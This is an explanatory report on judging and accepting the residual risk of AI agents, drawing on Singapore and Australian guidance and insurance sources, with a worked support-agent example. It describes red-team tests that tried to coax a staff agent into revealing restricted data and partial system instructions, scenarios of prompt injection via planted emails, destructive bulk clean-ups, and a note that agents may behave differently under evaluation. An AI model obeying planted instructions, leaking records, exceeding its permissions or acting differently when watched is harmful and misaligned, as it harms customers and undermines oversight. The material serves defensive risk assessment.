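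An IMDA case study describes how Knovel Engineering tested access limits across a whole system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The test checked whether an internal agent that answers staff questions would reveal data to the wrong people. The testers used seven accounts and covered four business areas. They held long conversations from restricted accounts, gradually moving towards forbidden topics such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The support company could run a similar test by writing in as one customer and asking indirectly about another.

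### ARC's fact-checking agent

GovTech's guidance for developers who use the ARC framework has no standard template for assessing residual risk, because the assessment depends so much on the use case. It suggests asking where harm could still occur despite the controls and what limitations the controls have. For example, Khoo and colleagues note that a filter trained on past attacks may not recognise a new one. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the team has to add more measures, which need not be technical.

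The worked example is a fact-checking system made up of six agents. They break a text into claims, choose which ones to check, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge the evidence. After choosing controls for the six risks above its threshold, the team identified three residual risks:

| Residual risk | Why the controls may not be enough | What the team plans to do |
|---|---|---|
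| Sophisticated prompt injection | Attack techniques keep evolving | Monitor the system's calls and outputs for anything unusual |
| Cascading hallucination | An early false claim can pass through several later checks | Collect user feedback and compare it with the system's reasoning |
| Poor judgement of sources | The system may not recognise unreliable sources in specialised fields | Start with small pilots in specific fields, with experts checking the answers |

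In the cascading hallucination, the checks fail together because the later ones inherit the same false claim. The controls against prompt injection have a similar weakness. Four of the six risks involve prompt injection, and two of those four share the same type of input filter as a control.

The pilots are the strongest of the planned measures because they limit how many people a mistake can affect. Monitoring and feedback mostly help after something has gone wrong. The example includes no rescoring of the risks, no record of who accepted them, and no date for the planned periodic reviews. That may be enough for a largely internal tool that only reads data. The support agent pays out money and writes to strangers, so its company needs a more formal decision about the remaining risk.

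### Accept, reduce, transfer or do not deploy

With the main controls in place, the four scenarios might score as follows:

| Scenario | Inherent score (impact/likelihood) | Residual score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted instructions leak records | 5/4 | 3/2 | Reduce, then accept |
| B: wrong or duplicate refund | 2/5 | 2/5 | Accept |
| C: stolen token | 5/2 | 4/2 | Reduce, and transfer part of the cost |
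| D: mistaken clean-up | 4/3 | 2/3 | Accept, but leave bulk changes to staff |

A's new score covers only a leak of one customer's record. The company should add a separate entry, scored 5/1, for a leak of the whole database through a flaw in the one-customer limit. Otherwise the lower score would hide the worst outcome.

The controls may have cut wrong refunds from 24 a year to eight, but B's score hasn't changed because eight a year still counts as "almost certain" on GovTech's scale. The improvement shows only when the risk is measured in money.

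C improves because the company now limits the agent's token to 100 records an hour. If the company notices the theft within a day, the thief gets at most 2,400 records. In D, the hourly edit limit means an eight-hour clean-up can damage at most 240 records, which would cost about $1,200 to repair by hand. The mistake is still as likely as before.

An organization can decide against deploying an agent for some tasks and still use it for others. The automation company Dayos keeps its IT agent away from the riskiest 10% of tickets, and according to IMDA, Dayos will reconsider specific actions once safeguards have proved effective in real use. If scenario A were still too risky, the support company could have the agent draft replies and have staff send them.

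### Contracts and insurance

Transferring a risk means arranging for someone else to pay part of any loss. If a supplier runs the agent, the company can try to do this in the contract. IMDA advises organisations to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. The company should also check whether the contract caps the supplier's liability. If the cap is a year's fees of $30,000, a leak that causes a $1.5 million loss would still cost the company $1.47 million.

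Insurance is less certain to cover losses involving AI than it used to be. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ordinary business policies paid for these losses for years because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include the support agent's model. A leak of customer records is more likely to fall under a cyber policy, so the company should check that policy for similar wording.

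Insurers also have to worry about failures that aren't independent. Lyons describes a badly calibrated AI camera that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September study by the research organisation RAND that found the same problem across companies. If many of them depend on one model, a single failure can affect them all.

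RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover some of them, and those whose policies don't mention AI. The last group is the largest. Their customers might get paid, but a dispute is more likely. RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted the new exclusion.

Opinions differ on how serious the problem of insuring AI liability is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to help build an AI insurance market. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing policies already cover this liability, and they expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did.

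A company's next claim depends on the policy it holds now, even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the market. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports doubts about whether policies cover losses from agents that use access their owners gave them. Scenarios A, B and D all involve such losses. The company should send its insurer the four scenarios and ask for a written answer on whether the policy covers each one.

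### Who may accept the risk

The person who accepts a risk should have authority over whatever the company could lose, and preferably shouldn't be the person who most wants to launch the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define risk ownership in their policies. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access.

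IMDA's case studies show two ways to organise the judging of remaining risk. At PwC Singapore, which uses an agent to draft internal reports, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and a third team builds and monitors the system. The people who built the controls are therefore not the only ones who judge them. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels by how freely they can act. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at the highest may need a review by the company's system architects.

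At the support company, Marta could accept scenario B, which costs a few thousand dollars a year at most. The operations director could accept A and D, and the managing director could accept C. But none of them can accept a risk on behalf of the customers, who would suffer much of the harm from a leak. Signing off on a risk doesn't change the company's legal duties to those customers.

Someone also has to track the total risk across all agents. If ten agents each have a 6% yearly chance of a leak, and their failures are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one leak a year. A manager who sees only one agent's assessment would miss this combined risk. If all ten agents use the same model, one new attack could also affect several of them in the same week.

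### A sample acceptance record

For scenario A, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Planted instructions make the support agent leak a customer's record |
| Estimate | 6% a year, or 11% if the reviewer catches nothing that the filter misses |
| Worst outcome | The whole customer database, if the one-customer limit has a flaw |
| Benefit | About 2,000 hours of staff time a year, at five minutes an email |
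| Owner | Daniel, operations director |
| Adviser | The security lead, who ran the joint tests |
| Conditions | The limit, filter and review all stay in place, staff test the limit every month, and the agent stops if any of the three fails |
| Expiry | 30 September, six months after Daniel signs |
| Events that force reassessment | A new connector, a new model, wider permissions, an incident, or more than three planted emails in a month |
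| If nobody renews it | The agent drafts replies and staff send them |

Each of these events undermines part of the estimate. A new connector may give data another way out of the company. A new model makes the 10% success rate out of date, and wider permissions increase the possible loss. More planted emails would make the figure of 12 a year too low.

An incident should change the estimate considerably, even though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Suppose the company thought there was a 90% chance that the true rate was 0.06 leaks a year and a 10% chance that it was 0.6. If a leak occurs within the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises to about 46%.

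IMDA says that changes in the business, the agent's performance or regulation should also lead to a review. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. This saves effort, but even a small edit to the support agent's instructions could lead it to start a mistaken clean-up. The company should therefore repeat its standard tests after every change, even one that doesn't need a new signature.

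The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, such as attackers getting better or an employee switching off a control. If the agent carries on as before when the date passes, people will soon ignore the date and it will stop working as a safeguard.

### Low-risk tasks only, or case by case

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA advises them to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits.

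The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet measure the risk well. They warn that existing tests can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Until practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Another advantage of a simple rule is that managers can't use an optimistic estimate to get around it.

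The rule is ambiguous because the agencies don't say whether "low-risk" refers to risk before or after controls. If it means after, a refund tool with tight limits might qualify. "Non-sensitive" is stricter, since customer records remain sensitive however well the company protects them. The same guidance also covers human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to take more risk than they advise.

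IMDA's approach takes into account the risks of leaving the work to employees, who also refund the wrong customer and fall for fraudulent emails. A company should therefore compare the agent's residual risk with the error rate of its current process. A blanket rule could leave it with a worse process. However, employees usually make mistakes more slowly, and a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, while an agent may fall for the same email every time.

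Benefits are much easier to measure than risks, which is a weakness of weighing the two against each other. The support company can count 2,000 saved hours, but its estimate of scenario A depends on several guesses. The company also gets most of the benefit, while its customers bear much of the harm. IMDA doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company that wants to go ahead can usually find a way to justify doing so.

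In practice, the positions are more similar than they sound. IMDA advises against using the personal assistant OpenClaw in its default form on systems that handle sensitive data or payments. It also describes how GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on low-risk systems and without MCP servers. GovTech prepared further controls before widening access. The agencies also recommend starting small and expanding in stages.

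The agencies' rule is the better starting point for the support company. The agent could sort emails and draft general answers without opening customer records. The company could move to IMDA's approach once it has tested its controls together and collected some months of its own data. A company that can't do those tests has little basis for weighing the risk and should keep to low-risk tasks.

### Accepting a small risk when the estimate is uncertain

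Suppose the company will tolerate a 10% yearly chance of leaking one customer's record. The estimate for scenario A is 6%, so Daniel concludes that the risk is acceptable. He knows the estimate is uncertain, but reasons that it is as likely to be too high as too low.

However, the true chance can be at most six percentage points below the estimate, but it can be far above it. If attackers have found a way around both the filter and the reviewer, the yearly chance is 72%. If Daniel thinks there is a 20% chance of this and is 80% sure of the 6% figure, the overall chance is about 19%, nearly twice what the company will tolerate. His best guess is still 6%, but he should compare the 19% with the company's limit.

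He can also ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change his decision. The yearly chance reaches 10% when about 0.87% of planted emails succeed, compared with the estimated 0.5%. If the reviewer catches none of the emails that the filter misses, 1% succeed, which is too high. The decision therefore depends on how many of those emails the reviewer catches, which nobody has measured.

Refusing every uncertain risk would be too strict, since the company would then never use a new system, and its estimates of its employees' mistakes are uncertain too. Uncertainty about likelihood is much easier to accept when something reliable limits the loss. Scenario B meets this condition because a daily cap limits total refunds and staff can find most errors within days. Scenario D meets it as long as the edit limit works and the company keeps earlier versions of its records.

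Scenario A meets it only if the one-customer limit holds. Daniel could then reasonably accept even a 19% chance of losing one record, but he would have to raise the company's 10% limit openly instead of relying on the 6% estimate. Without the one-customer limit, he would face a 19% chance of losing the whole database and should refuse.
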